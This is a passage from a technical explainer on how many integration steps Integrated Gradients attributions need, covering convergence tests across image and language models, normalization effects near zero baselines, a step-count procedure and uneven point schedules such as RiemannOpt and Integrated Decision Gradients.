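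In a language model, each token has hundreds or thousands of embedding coordinates, each with its own attribution. Achara and colleagues rank tokens by the L2 norm of these attributions. The resulting scores are never negative and need not add up to the change in output, so the completeness check has to use the original signed attributions rather than the token scores.

If a paper uses attributions only to reach some other result, the most relevant test may be to repeat the whole analysis with different step counts. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a study of language models, does this for its main measurement, a difference in the similarity of attributions. It used 7 steps and repeated the calculation with 1 to 6.

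| Steps | Difference in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

The result is positive at every step count and clearly different from zero from 4 steps onwards, but its size is less certain. It is 0.10 at both 2 and 3 steps and then triples at 4, so matching values at two consecutive step counts don't show that the calculation has converged. From 4 to 7 steps it drifts down slightly, and the table doesn't show where it would settle. The intervals come from resampling the data, so they don't include the integration error. A run with 50 or 100 steps would show whether 0.26 is close to the final value.

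## How many steps different models need

Published studies that apply IG to neural networks use between 5 and 2,048 steps. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from what the researchers chose to explain and how strictly they tested convergence.

### Image classifiers and early text models

The 100–1,000 steps in the 2017 paper were for an LSTM translation network. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the probability of each output token to the input tokens, using a baseline that set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. A probability output and a zero baseline can each make the integral harder to approximate, so "highly nonlinear" may describe the output and baseline as much as the network.

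In 2021, Hesse and colleagues measured convergence for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on the ImageNet validation images. They computed pixel attributions with each power of two from 1 to 256 steps and averaged the absolute difference from the attributions at 300 steps. They judged 128 steps sufficient and used that number in their other experiments.

The reference was 300 steps because that was the top of the range in the 2017 paper. If the error falls as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of steps, the difference between the 128-step and 300-step results is only 57% of the true error at 128 steps. At 256 steps, the difference is only 15% of the true error. Because error is measured against the 300-step result, the curve has to approach zero near 300 steps, whether or not the attributions are accurate there.

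In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) explained the sentiment predictions of small transformers such as DistilBERT, choosing settings that kept the average relative completeness gap below 5%. For plain IG, the gap fell as they added steps. They also tested a bent path that stays closer to real word embeddings. On that path they started with 30 points and doubled the density three times, which reduced the average gap from 4.9% to 3.7%, 2.8% and 1.9%. An error proportional to $1/m$ would have halved each time. The gap shrank by a factor of only 1.3 in each of the first two doublings and 1.5 in the third, which suggests that the points were still too far apart for the usual rate to apply.

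### Twenty steps on feature maps

Far fewer steps can be enough for a hidden layer. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a concept such as "striped" contributes to a class such as "zebra". It applies IG to a convolutional layer's feature maps, the grids of numbers the layer passes on, with the class logit as the output, an all-zeros baseline and the trapezoidal rule. It then combines the attributions into one concept score per image, between 0 and 1.

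Their main experiments used 300 steps. To test whether fewer would be enough, they recomputed the scores for five concept-class pairs, using 200 images per pair and seven layers in each of three networks.

| Network | Mean error, 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Rank correlation, 20 steps | Time, 20 steps (min:s) | Time, 300 steps (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.9997 | 3:27 | 23:43 |
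| ResNet50V2 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.9999 | 2:16 | 6:32 |
| VGG16 | 0.0019 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.9985 | 2:28 | 16:04 |

The errors and correlations are relative to 300 steps, and the times are per pair. Even at 20 steps, the rank correlation is above 0.998 for all three networks. Going from 300 steps to 20 reduces the number of steps by a factor of 15 but the time by only a factor of 3 to 7, presumably because some of the work doesn't depend on the number of steps.

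These numbers are good evidence that 20 steps are enough for concept scores, but much weaker evidence about heatmaps. The rank correlation compares the order of images by concept score, not the order of features within an image. Each score adds up attributions from a whole layer, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. De Santis and colleagues also rescale the attributions before combining them, which removes any error common to all of them.

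The VGG16 errors fall by a factor of about 6 between 20 and 100 steps, which gives a rough idea of the convergence rate. When measured against a 300-step reference, an error proportional to $1/m$ would fall by a factor of 7, and one proportional to $1/m^2$ by a factor of 28. The trapezoidal rule therefore seems to converge at about $1/m$ here instead of its faster $1/m^2$ rate, as one would expect for a ReLU network.

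### Language models

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, ran one of the few step-count tests on language models with billions of parameters. They had models explain their answers to reasoning questions and then revise the explanations. One form of feedback was the five words in the question that most influenced the answer, as measured by IG.

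One study tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on 100 questions from each of three data sets, with the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline. For Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the completeness gap changed little after about 500 steps. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap varied more and fell more slowly. The study therefore used 500 steps for the first three models and 1,000 for Qwen. It suggests architectural differences as a possible explanation but didn't test this.

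It isn't clear that their application needed so many steps. They chose the step counts based on the completeness gap, but the feedback depends only on which five words rank highest, and they don't report whether these words changed between 100 and 500 steps. Feedback based on attention weights, which take only a single forward pass to compute, worked about as well as feedback based on IG. After two rounds of revision, the average share of unfaithful explanations was 36.6% with attention and 36.8% with IG.

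Achara and colleagues used even more points in their study of a language model's uncertainty about medical questions, with 512 for 123 of the 128 baseline questions and 2,048 for the other five. Comparable tests on models much larger than 8 billion parameters are hard to find.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) gives a reference range of 20 to 1,000 steps for transformers and adds that the right number depends heavily on the application. The range matches the 2017 paper's two ranges combined, although that paper didn't test a transformer. A range this wide isn't much help, since 1,000 steps require 50 times as much computation as 20.

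The table compares the studies that report a step count for a particular kind of model.

| Source | Model | Layer explained | Output | Rule | Criterion | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues | LSTM translation network | input embeddings | token probability | right | sum close to change in output | 100–1,000 |
| Hesse and colleagues | AlexNet | pixels | class logit | not specified | mean difference from 300 steps | 128 |
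| De Santis and colleagues | VGG16, ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 | feature maps | class logit | trapezoidal | concept scores compared with 300 steps | 20–50 |
| Wang and Atanasova | Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | input embeddings | answer tokens | not specified | completeness gap levels off | 500 |
| Wang and Atanasova | Qwen2.5 7B | input embeddings | answer tokens | not specified | completeness gap levels off | 1,000 |

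None of these step counts comes from a comparison with exact attributions. Hesse and colleagues made such a comparison, but only for networks without biases, where a single gradient is enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur's small CIFAR-10 classifiers needed 92 to 278 steps on average to come within 5% of the exact attributions. It would be surprising if 128 steps brought the error below 5% on every ImageNet classifier.

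### Five steps in circuit finding

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models often use only five steps. They look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole network. The direct way to test a connection, or edge, is to replace its signal with the one from a slightly different prompt and see how the output changes. Testing every edge this way is slow, since even GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 of them.

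Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects from a single gradient, but it can miss an important edge whose gradient happens to be near zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed the remedy from IG. Their method, EAP-IG, gives the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\Bigl(z' + \frac km(z - z')\Bigr)$$

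where $z$ and $z'$ are the input embeddings of the original and altered prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on those prompts, and the derivative of the loss $L$ is with respect to the input of $v$. They chose $m = 5$ and justify the choice in an appendix. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits preserved the model's behaviour as well as EAP's circuits or better.

So few steps might work partly because the two prompts usually differ in only a word or two, such as "keys" and "key", which makes the path short. The scores also serve only to select edges. The researchers can then test the circuit directly by replacing the signals on all the other edges, and this test doesn't depend on the accuracy of the integral.

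But the completeness gap can't confirm the choice of step count, because the scores need not add up to the change in the loss even with infinitely many steps. The path is straight in the input embeddings, but the signals inside the network generally follow curves. The formula multiplies an average gradient by the total change in the signal, as if the signal moved in a straight line.

A variant of EAP-IG instead moves the internal signals along straight lines, which requires a separate set of steps for every layer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, compared the two. The original version scored higher on 9 of 11 combinations of model and task, equal on one and lower on one. If more computation is needed at all, it would therefore be better used for more steps along the original path than for the variant.

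The choice of loss can further reduce the number of useful steps. One common loss, the KL divergence, measures how much the model's output distribution differs from its distribution on the original prompt. Its gradient is zero at the original prompt because the two distributions are identical there. A five-step right sum includes that point, so only four of its gradients contribute.

Using five steps has become a loose convention. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), for example, uses five because Hanna and colleagues recommend it. A related method in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* gave an effect about three times as large with four steps as with three, so five may be barely enough for a new model or task. Repeating the selection with 10 and 20 steps would take much less time than testing every edge.

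### Depth and the choice of layer

IG on a hidden layer integrates gradients only through the part of the network above that layer. InceptionV3 computes its logits from the last feature maps with an average and one linear layer, so each logit is a linear function of these maps and a single gradient gives exact attributions. VGG16 has two fully connected ReLU layers above its last convolution, so its integrand still has jumps. This probably helps explain why VGG16 had the largest errors in the feature-map test, although it has far fewer layers than the other two networks.

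Depth matters mainly because each nonlinear layer above the explained one can add variation to the integrand. Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest network needed about twice as many steps as their smallest. However, the VGG16 result shows that the total number of layers predicts the step count poorly. *LIG* (2026) goes furthest in using hidden layers, applying IG within one transformer layer at a time, typically with a right Riemann sum of 32 steps.

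### Saturating probabilities

A probability output can need many more steps than the corresponding logit. Suppose that the log odds of the class, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by $\Delta$ at a constant rate along the path, taking $p$ from almost 0 to almost 1. The directional derivative of the log odds is constant, so a single gradient is enough to integrate it exactly. The directional derivative of the probability has a peak whose width at half its height is $3.5/\Delta$ of the path's length.

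Evenly spaced points $1/m$ apart integrate this bump with a worst-case relative error of about

$$\frac{2u}{\sinh u}, \qquad u = \frac{2\pi^2 m}{\Delta}$$

This is 5% when $u \approx 6.2$, so the rule needs about $\Delta/3$ steps. Left, right and midpoint sums all need the same number of steps because the integrand is nearly zero at both ends of the path.

For $\Delta = 50$, the formula gives about 16 steps. If the same rise happens within a tenth of the path, the bump is ten times narrower and the number goes up to about 160. Beyond that number of steps, the error falls very quickly, so a user who sees a large gap at 100 steps may find almost none at 200.

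### The baseline

The baseline determines which inputs the path passes through. A nearby baseline, such as the altered prompt in circuit finding, usually gives a path with little variation. A distant one, such as a black image or zero embeddings, can take the path through inputs on which the network behaves very differently.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the integration error. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the all-zero baseline with the average feature maps of random images, the concept scores changed by a mean of 0.009 to 0.017, depending on the network. This is 5 to 80 times the change from using 20 steps instead of 300. For their application, testing a second baseline would be a better use of computation than adding steps.

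### Normalization layers and a zero baseline

A zero baseline can cause particular trouble in transformers, because they contain normalization layers. A common type, RMS normalization, divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry plus a small constant $\varepsilon$, which prevents division by zero. A typical value is $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. (Layer normalization works the same way after subtracting the mean.)

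Take an embedding $x$ whose mean squared entry is 1. At path position $\alpha$ the normalization layer receives $\alpha x$ and produces

$$\frac{\alpha x}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \varepsilon}} = f(\alpha)\,x, \qquad f(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\varepsilon}}$$

The factor $f$ rises from 0 to almost exactly 1, but 98.8% of the rise happens before $\alpha = 0.02$. Its derivative is

$$f'(\alpha) = \frac{\varepsilon}{(\alpha^2+\varepsilon)^{3/2}}$$

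which is 316 at the baseline, 1.2 at $\alpha = 0.02$ and 0.00001 at the input. If the model's output were simply $f$, the exact attribution would be 1.000. With 50 steps, the standard rules give the following results.

| Rule | Gradients | Computed attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 0.029 |
| Left | 50 | 6.35 |
| Trapezoidal, 50 intervals | 51 | 3.19 |
| Midpoint | 50 | 0.18 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 50 | 0.996 |

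The right sum recovers only about 3% of the change because its first point, at 0.02, comes after nearly all of the rise. The left sum overshoots more than sixfold because it applies the baseline slope of 316 to the whole first interval. Gauss-Legendre does well because two of its 50 points lie before $\alpha = 0.003$.

A left or right sum would need about 3,200 steps to come within 5%, and a midpoint or trapezoidal rule would need about 240. The choice of rule matters far more here than it did for Sotoudeh and Thakur's ReLU networks. Two studies of the same transformer could report very different attributions if they used different rules, even with 50 steps each.

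How much of this applies to a real model depends on the size of its embeddings. If their entries have a root mean square of $s$ instead of 1, then $\varepsilon/s^2$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in $f$. For $s = 0.02$ this is 0.025, and $f$ rises over a large part of the path, so a 50-step right sum is only about 6% too low. Transformers also have skip connections that carry $\alpha x$ past the normalization layer, so activations in later layers keep changing after $f$ has levelled off. The calculation with $f$ alone therefore shows only what can go wrong, and each model needs to be tested separately.

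*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.2. It applies IG to a token's logit with a zero baseline and 20 evenly spaced points, and finds very large gradients near $\alpha = 0.01$ that dominate the integral. Most of the resulting attribution goes to the first few tokens of the prompt. In the paper's example, this hides the word that decides the answer. According to the paper, this happens because inputs near the baseline are unlike anything the model saw in training, and because language models tend to attend to the earliest tokens regardless of content (a pattern called an attention sink).

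The paper doesn't mention normalization as a cause, but normalization would also produce large gradients close to a zero baseline. The two explanations are compatible, since attention sinks could determine which tokens receive the attribution, and normalization could determine how large the gradients are. Measuring the size of the vectors that enter the first normalization layer would help separate the two effects. At $\alpha = 0.01$, that layer's output has 95% of its full size if $s = 1$, but only 6% if $s = 0.02$.

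It is also unclear how much of the 20-point attribution is numerical error. If the integrand were $f'$, a point at 0.01 would add 0.43 to the sum and a point at 0.001 would add 13.7, although the exact integral is 1. *Jacobian Scopes* concludes that IG performs poorly for language models, and in its tests on Llama 3.2 3B, IG found influential tokens less reliably than input times gradient. Repeating the tests with several hundred points, or with Gauss-Legendre quadrature, would show whether the poor results come from IG itself or from the 20-point sum.

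A baseline of nonzero embeddings largely avoids the problem. On the straight line between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, for instance, the length never falls below 71% of its value at the ends, so the normalization factor changes gradually. Wang and Atanasova used such a baseline, made of end-of-sequence embeddings, but their models still needed 500 to 1,000 steps by their criterion, so normalization near zero can't be the only reason language models need many steps.

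### Choosing a step count

Because published step counts transfer poorly, it is safest to measure how many steps are needed on a sample of the inputs to be explained. The following procedure uses the trapezoidal rule because its points can be reused when the number of intervals doubles.

1. Fix the model, layer, output, baseline and integration rule. A change to any of them can change the number of steps, so the test has to use the same settings as the final run.
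2. Draw about 100 inputs at random. If none of them fails at some step count, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all inputs would.
3. Compute the gradients at 1,025 evenly spaced points for each input. Subsets of these points give the attributions for 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 1,024 intervals without further gradients.
4. At each step count $m$, add up the absolute differences from the attributions at $m/2$ and divide by the sum of the absolute attributions at $m$. Compute the relative completeness gap as well. If only the top five words matter, also check whether they stay the same.
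5. Choose the smallest $m$ at which at least 95% of the inputs pass all the checks, for example with a limit of 5%, and still pass at $2m$. The second condition guards against lucky results from jumps in the integrand.
6. Run all the inputs at this $m$ and repeat the checks on each one. Add steps for those that fail.

The gap belongs in the fourth step because it can reveal errors that the comparison misses. Some variants of IG lack this safeguard. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's prediction among its layers, uses an estimator whose contributions have the right sum for any number of steps. The paper concludes that the step count no longer affects accuracy. This is true of each layer's total, which is the difference between two outputs. But if a user divides that total among the layer's coordinates, the shares can still depend on the step count, and only comparing step counts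 would show this.

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts to explain. In the sample of 100, 96 pass at 256 intervals and the other four need 1,024. *Jacobian Scopes* reports 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 seconds for a backward pass on a short translation prompt, using a single workstation graphics card, so we can assume 0.096 seconds per gradient.

| Stage | Prompts | Gradients per prompt | Total gradients | Hours |
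|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 | 1,025 | 102,500 | 2.7 |
| Main run, 256 intervals | 10,000 | 257 | 2,570,000 | 68.5 |
| Extra points for failures | 400 | 768 | 307,200 | 8.2 |
| Total | | | 2,979,700 | about 79 |

Using 1,024 intervals for every prompt would take 10.25 million gradients, or about 273 hours. The sample adds less than three hours and can avoid about 70% of that computation. Four failures out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 10%, so the extra points could take between 2 and 20 hours, which would still leave most of the saving. Batching would reduce all these times.

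Achara and colleagues allocated their points in a similar way. Their final calculation used 73,216 gradients, 28% of the 262,144 they would have needed to use 2,048 points for every baseline question. This count excludes earlier runs and diagnostic checks. They never ran the uniform calculation, so they don't know how accurate it would have been. A user who follows the procedure above could check its accuracy for a few prompts by also running them at 2,048 intervals.

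## Placing steps unevenly and adapting them to the model

A rule with evenly spaced points evaluates gradients as densely where the integrand is flat as where it changes quickly. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, give an example from the InceptionV3 classifier. A quarter of the way from the baseline to the photograph, the class probability was already 0.83, and at the end it was 0.89. Moving some points from the last three quarters of such a path to the first quarter can reduce the error without adding gradients. But the best positions depend on the model, and finding them takes some computation.

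### The best density of points

For a left sum with steps of unequal lengths $h_k$, *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* gives an approximate upper bound on the error,

$$\frac12\sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\,h_k^2$$

where $g$ is the integrand. To find the best step lengths, let $\rho(\alpha)$ be the density of points, meaning the number of steps per unit of path length near $\alpha$. It integrates to the total number of steps $m$, and a step near $\alpha$ has length $1/\rho(\alpha)$. If we treat one factor $h_k$ in each term as $d\alpha$, the bound becomes

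$$\frac12\int_0^1 \frac{|g'(\alpha)|}{\rho(\alpha)}\,d\alpha$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

$$\left(\int_0^1\sqrt{|g'|}\,d\alpha\right)^2 \le \int_0^1\frac{|g'|}{\rho}\,d\alpha\,\int_0^1\rho\,d\alpha = m\int_0^1\frac{|g'|}{\rho}\,d\alpha$$

so the bound cannot be smaller than $\bigl(\int\sqrt{|g'|}\,d\alpha\bigr)^2/(2m)$. It equals this minimum when $\rho$ is proportional to $\sqrt{|g'|}$. Where the integrand is 100 times steeper, the points should therefore be 10 times closer together.

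For evenly spaced points, the bound is $\int|g'|\,d\alpha/(2m)$. Suppose $|g'|$ is 100 on one tenth of the path and 1 on the rest. The best density then puts 53% of the points in the steep tenth and reduces the bound to about a third of its value for even spacing. The error still falls only as $1/m$, so halving it takes twice as many steps.

At the best density, every step contributes the same amount to the bound. *Monte Carlo integration of $C^r$ functions with adaptive variance reduction* (2022) describes a more general version, in which the best partition equalizes the errors of the subintervals. The power of the derivative in the density depends on the integration rule. The midpoint rule's error on a single interval is about $|g''|h^3/24$, so the density of its points should be proportional to the cube root of $|g''|$. Since all features share the same points, a schedule for a whole attribution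 map should use the sum of the features' absolute slopes in place of $|g'|$.

A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, because the bound ignores the signs of the errors. For example, an integrand that rises linearly from 0 at the baseline to 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and then falls linearly to 0 at the input has an exact integral of 0.5. With 12 steps, the best density puts 3 before the peak and 9 after it, which lowers the bound from 0.083 to 0.067. Yet the left sum with this schedule is 0.533, which is further from the exact integral than the evenly spaced left sum of 0.494.

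Even spacing does better here because the errors of a left sum with equal steps cancel when the integrand starts and ends at the same value. Unequal steps disturb this cancellation. Trapezoidal weights on the same uneven points remove the problem and give exactly 0.5 in this example. This matters for probability outputs because their integrands are often close to zero at both ends of the path.

### Allotting steps by the change in probability

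Bhat and Raychowdhury's algorithm takes an image, a baseline, a total number of steps and a number of intervals. It divides the path into intervals of equal length and runs the network once at each boundary, so $n$ intervals take $n + 1$ extra forward passes and no extra gradients. If the class probability changes by $\Delta_j$ over interval $j$, the algorithm gives that interval

$$m_j = m\,\frac{\sqrt{|\Delta_j|}}{\sum_i\sqrt{|\Delta_i|}}$$

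steps. It then runs ordinary IG with even spacing inside each interval and adds up the results.

Suppose that in the opening example the probability starts near 0 and the last 0.06 of the rise is spread evenly over the last three quarters of the path. With four intervals and 100 steps, the first interval gets 68 steps and the others get about 11 each. Without the square root, steps would be proportional to the rise in each interval, and the first would get 93 and the others about 2 each. Bhat and Raychowdhury tried this and found that it left too few steps for the flatter stretches, so they added the square root.

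On ImageNet photographs with InceptionV3, the algorithm needed 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing to bring the absolute completeness gap below 0.02, and 3.6 times fewer to bring it below 0.005. The running time fell by almost the same factors, since the extra forward passes took only 0.2–3.2% of it. Adding intervals reduced the gap at first, but with more than eight the gap grew again because some intervals received almost no steps.

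Bhat and Raychowdhury's formula uses the square root of the change in output, while the bound in the derivation above calls for the square root of the change in gradient. If the output rises steeply but the gradients stay constant, one gradient is enough for that stretch, but the algorithm still gives it many steps. For a probability that rises in an S-shaped curve, the two quantities are large on roughly the same part of the path, and with eight intervals or fewer the difference between them is often too small to matter.

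The difference does matter when features cancel in the output. Take

$$F(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \min(x_3,\tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-\tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-\tfrac12)$$

with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. The output rises by ½ in the first half of the path and doesn't change in the second, so with two intervals the formula puts every step in the first half. The computed attributions are 0, 0 and ½, whereas the exact ones are ½, −½ and ½. The completeness gap is zero, so the measure that Bhat and Raychowdhury use to evaluate their algorithm would not reveal the error. A minimum number of steps for every interval reduces this risk.

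### One schedule for each model

The algorithm in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, called RiemannOpt, computes a schedule once and reuses it for every image. Its inputs are a sample of images and the number of steps that the user wants. The published version works as follows:

1. Draw 200 correctly classified images and compute the gradients at 128 evenly spaced points on each path.
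2. Estimate each feature's slope $|g'|$ from the difference between neighbouring points, and average the slopes over all features and images.
3. Interpolate between these averages to get one curve of $|g'|$ against $\alpha$.
4. Search for the set of points that minimizes the error bound, using Powell's method, a numerical search that needs no derivatives.

The output is a list of path positions. The sample takes 25,600 gradients, or 0.64 per image when spread over the roughly 40,000 images in the paper's test. The search in the last step is optional, because the square-root formula gives nearly the same positions directly. This method adds up $\sqrt{|g'|}$ along the path and places a point each time the total has grown by a fixed amount. Doubling the number of points chosen this way keeps all the old ones, so the step-doubling check can reuse their gradients.

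The test used InceptionV3 and included two variants of IG that follow other paths. Blur IG starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Guided IG changes only pixels with small gradients at each step. The table gives the relative completeness gap.

| Steps | IG, even spacing | IG, RiemannOpt | Blur IG, even spacing | Blur IG, RiemannOpt | Guided IG, even spacing | Guided IG, RiemannOpt |
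|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 0.886 | 0.269 | 0.786 | 0.666 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 | 0.554 | 0.123 | 0.788 | 0.731 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.268 | 0.058 | 0.725 | 0.711 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.041 | 0.612 | 0.610 |

The paper's claim of up to a fourfold reduction in steps comes from Blur IG, where 16 scheduled steps give the same gap as 64 even ones. The reduction is smaller for plain IG. Sixteen scheduled steps give a slightly larger gap than 32 even ones, 64 scheduled steps match about 80 even ones, and at 128 steps the schedule makes almost no difference. None of the plain IG results meets the 5% target from the 2017 paper.

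The advantage shrinks because the two gaps fall at different rates. With the schedule, each doubling of the steps divides the gap by 1.8 or 1.9, close to the $1/m$ rate of a left sum. With even spacing, the factor grows from 1.9 to 2.3 and then 2.5. One would expect this if the integrand is small at both ends of the path, because the errors would then cancel in an even left sum but not in an uneven one. If this is right, even spacing would overtake the schedule beyond 128 steps, and trapezoidal weights would restore the schedule's advantage, but the paper tests neither prediction.

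Bhat and Raychowdhury found the opposite trend with the same network. Their savings grew as the threshold became stricter. Their algorithm adapts to each image and uses equal steps within each interval, and either difference could explain the result. A schedule based on average slopes can't be best for every image. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* shows similarly shaped slope curves for several individual images but doesn't report how much the gap varies between images.

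A schedule also depends on the model and the path. For plain IG with InceptionV3, the gradients change fastest around $\alpha = 0.1$, where the image has become bright enough for the network to recognize. The paper attributes this early point to training on images with randomly altered brightness. On the Blur IG path, the gradients change fastest around $\alpha = 0.8$, where most of the sharpening happens. A network with different training or a different baseline would therefore need its own schedule.

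### Why Guided IG keeps a large gap

Guided IG's relative gap stays above 0.6 at every step count, with or without the schedule. The paper explains the small improvement by noting that RiemannOpt's derivation assumes a fixed path on which only the points move. In Guided IG, the gradients at each point determine which pixels change next, so moving a point changes the rest of the path. The schedule was computed for the original path and no longer fits the new one.

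It doesn't fully explain why the gap is so large, since completeness also holds for curved paths. A likely reason is that at each step Guided IG selects pixels for their small gradients, then multiplies each pixel's change by that gradient. If the gradient grows as the pixel changes, the sum misses the growth, and these errors tend to have the same sign. More steps should reduce this bias, but they also change the path, so the results at 16 and 128 steps approximate different integrals. With RiemannOpt, the gap even rises from 0.666 at 16 steps to 0.731 at 32.

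The paper says 16 scheduled steps match 128 even steps for Guided IG. The gaps are similar, at 0.666 and 0.612, but both are far too large for the attributions to account for the change in output.

### Integrated Decision Gradients

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) combines uneven sampling with a change to the integrand. The method (IDG) first runs the network at $N$ evenly spaced points on the path from the baseline to the image to see how the class logit changes. It then distributes $M$ gradients along the path in proportion to the growth of the logit. Both $N$ and $M$ are 50 in the main experiments. In one example, 31 of the 50 gradients fall in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rises from 0 to 7.2.

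IDG also multiplies each gradient by the directional derivative $D(\alpha)$, so that gradients count for more where the logit rises quickly:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,D(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

IDG differs from IG even when computed exactly. Its attributions sum to $\int D(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$, which is generally not the change in output. For $x_1^2x_2$, the exact IDG attributions are 1.2 and 0.6, while IG's are ⅔ and ⅓. The IDG attributions sum to 1.8, although the output changes by 1. Doubling the logit quadruples the IDG attributions.

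Walker and colleagues state that IDG satisfies completeness when the output never decreases along the path, but $x_1^2x_2$ is a counterexample. Their proof changes the variable of integration from the path position to the output, then treats the result as an ordinary path integral and omits the factor for how fast the input moves as the output changes. The counterexample is consistent with Kamalov and colleagues' finding that weighted versions of IG generally lose completeness.

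The three algorithms compare as follows.

| | Change in probability | RiemannOpt | IDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one image, number of intervals and steps | sample of 200 images, number of steps | one image, $N$ and $M$ |
| Extra passes | $n+1$ forward, for every image | 25,600 gradients, once per model and path | $N$ forward, for every image |
| Points follow | root of the change in probability | average change in gradient | change in logit |
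| Output | IG attributions | path positions for all images | reweighted attributions |

Uneven sampling helps IDG more than it helps plain IG because the factor $D(\alpha)$ makes the integrand more concentrated, so evenly spaced points miss more of it. In one example, an IDG heatmap from 50 adaptive points looked as good as one from 600 even steps. An ablation on the ResNet101 classifier separates the effects of sampling and reweighting.

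| Score | IG, even | IG, adaptive | IDG, even | IDG, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.513 | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.586 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

Adaptive sampling improved plain IG's insertion score by 0.019 and its deletion score by 0.021, which Walker and colleagues conclude is not a meaningful improvement. On the same network, evenly sampled IG had an insertion score of 0.498 in their main experiment and 0.513 in the ablation. That difference of 0.015 is almost as large as the effect of adaptive sampling.

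Even this small improvement may not come from more accurate integration. The published algorithm rounds the number of gradients in each interval, so an interval gets none if the logit falls there or if it accounts for less than 1% of the logit's growth. Such intervals have little weight in IDG. If the ablation used the same rounding for plain IG, it left them out of the integral, which may have removed gradients that lower the scores. A comparison with plain IG at several thousand even steps would show whether adaptive sampling brings the scores closer to those of the exact attributions.

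*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) reduces the integration error by changing the path instead of the integration points. It computes a baseline close to each input, chosen so that the output has low curvature along the path. This reduces the largest slope of the integrand, which lowers the error bound of a Riemann sum. But the new baseline also changes the difference in output that the attributions explain, so the method doesn't help someone who needs attributions relative to a black image.

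### Smaller gaps with similar scores

RiemannOpt reduced the gap of plain IG by 43% at 16 steps, while adaptive sampling in the ResNet101 ablation raised the insertion score by less than 4%. The comparison is indirect because the experiments used different networks and algorithms, and the ablation doesn't report gaps. Still, there are good reasons why a large reduction in the gap may hardly change the scores.

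Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, which can be correct even when the gap is large. In that case, better-placed points correct the total but leave the scores unchanged. Many errors in the order don't affect the scores either, because the usual insertion and deletion tests change pixels in groups whose size equals the image's width in pixels. For a 224 by 224 image, reordering pixels within a group of 224 has no effect.

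Achara and colleagues found that token rankings can be nearly stable while the completeness gap is still large. For four constructed medical questions, they compared attributions computed from different numbers of randomly sampled points. With a baseline of zero embeddings, the median rank correlation was 0.984, but the median gap was 0.64 for an output between 0 and 1. With ordinary questions as baselines, the correlation was 0.995 and the gap was 0.065. In Liu and colleagues' digit network, the top-ranked pathways had also largely stopped changing by 64 steps.

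The exact attributions don't necessarily score best, because a more accurate integral may not better predict how the network responds when pixels are removed or restored. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* reports insertion scores up to 20% higher with its schedule, but acknowledges that the score was not designed to measure integration error. It assumes that accurate maps generally score better because inaccurate sums add noise, but the source of the visible noise is still disputed.

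### Adaptive quadrature

General-purpose integration software doesn't choose all its points beforehand. It estimates the error on each part of the interval and adds points where the estimate is large. *orderStatMoments* (2026) describes how R's `integrate()` function does this. It uses a Gauss–Kronrod rule, which extends a Gauss rule with additional points so that the same function values give two estimates of the integral. Their difference indicates the error. The procedure is:

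1. Apply the rule to the whole range.
2. Split the range in half and apply the rule to each half.
3. Find the subinterval with the largest estimated error, split it in half and apply the rule to the two new pieces.
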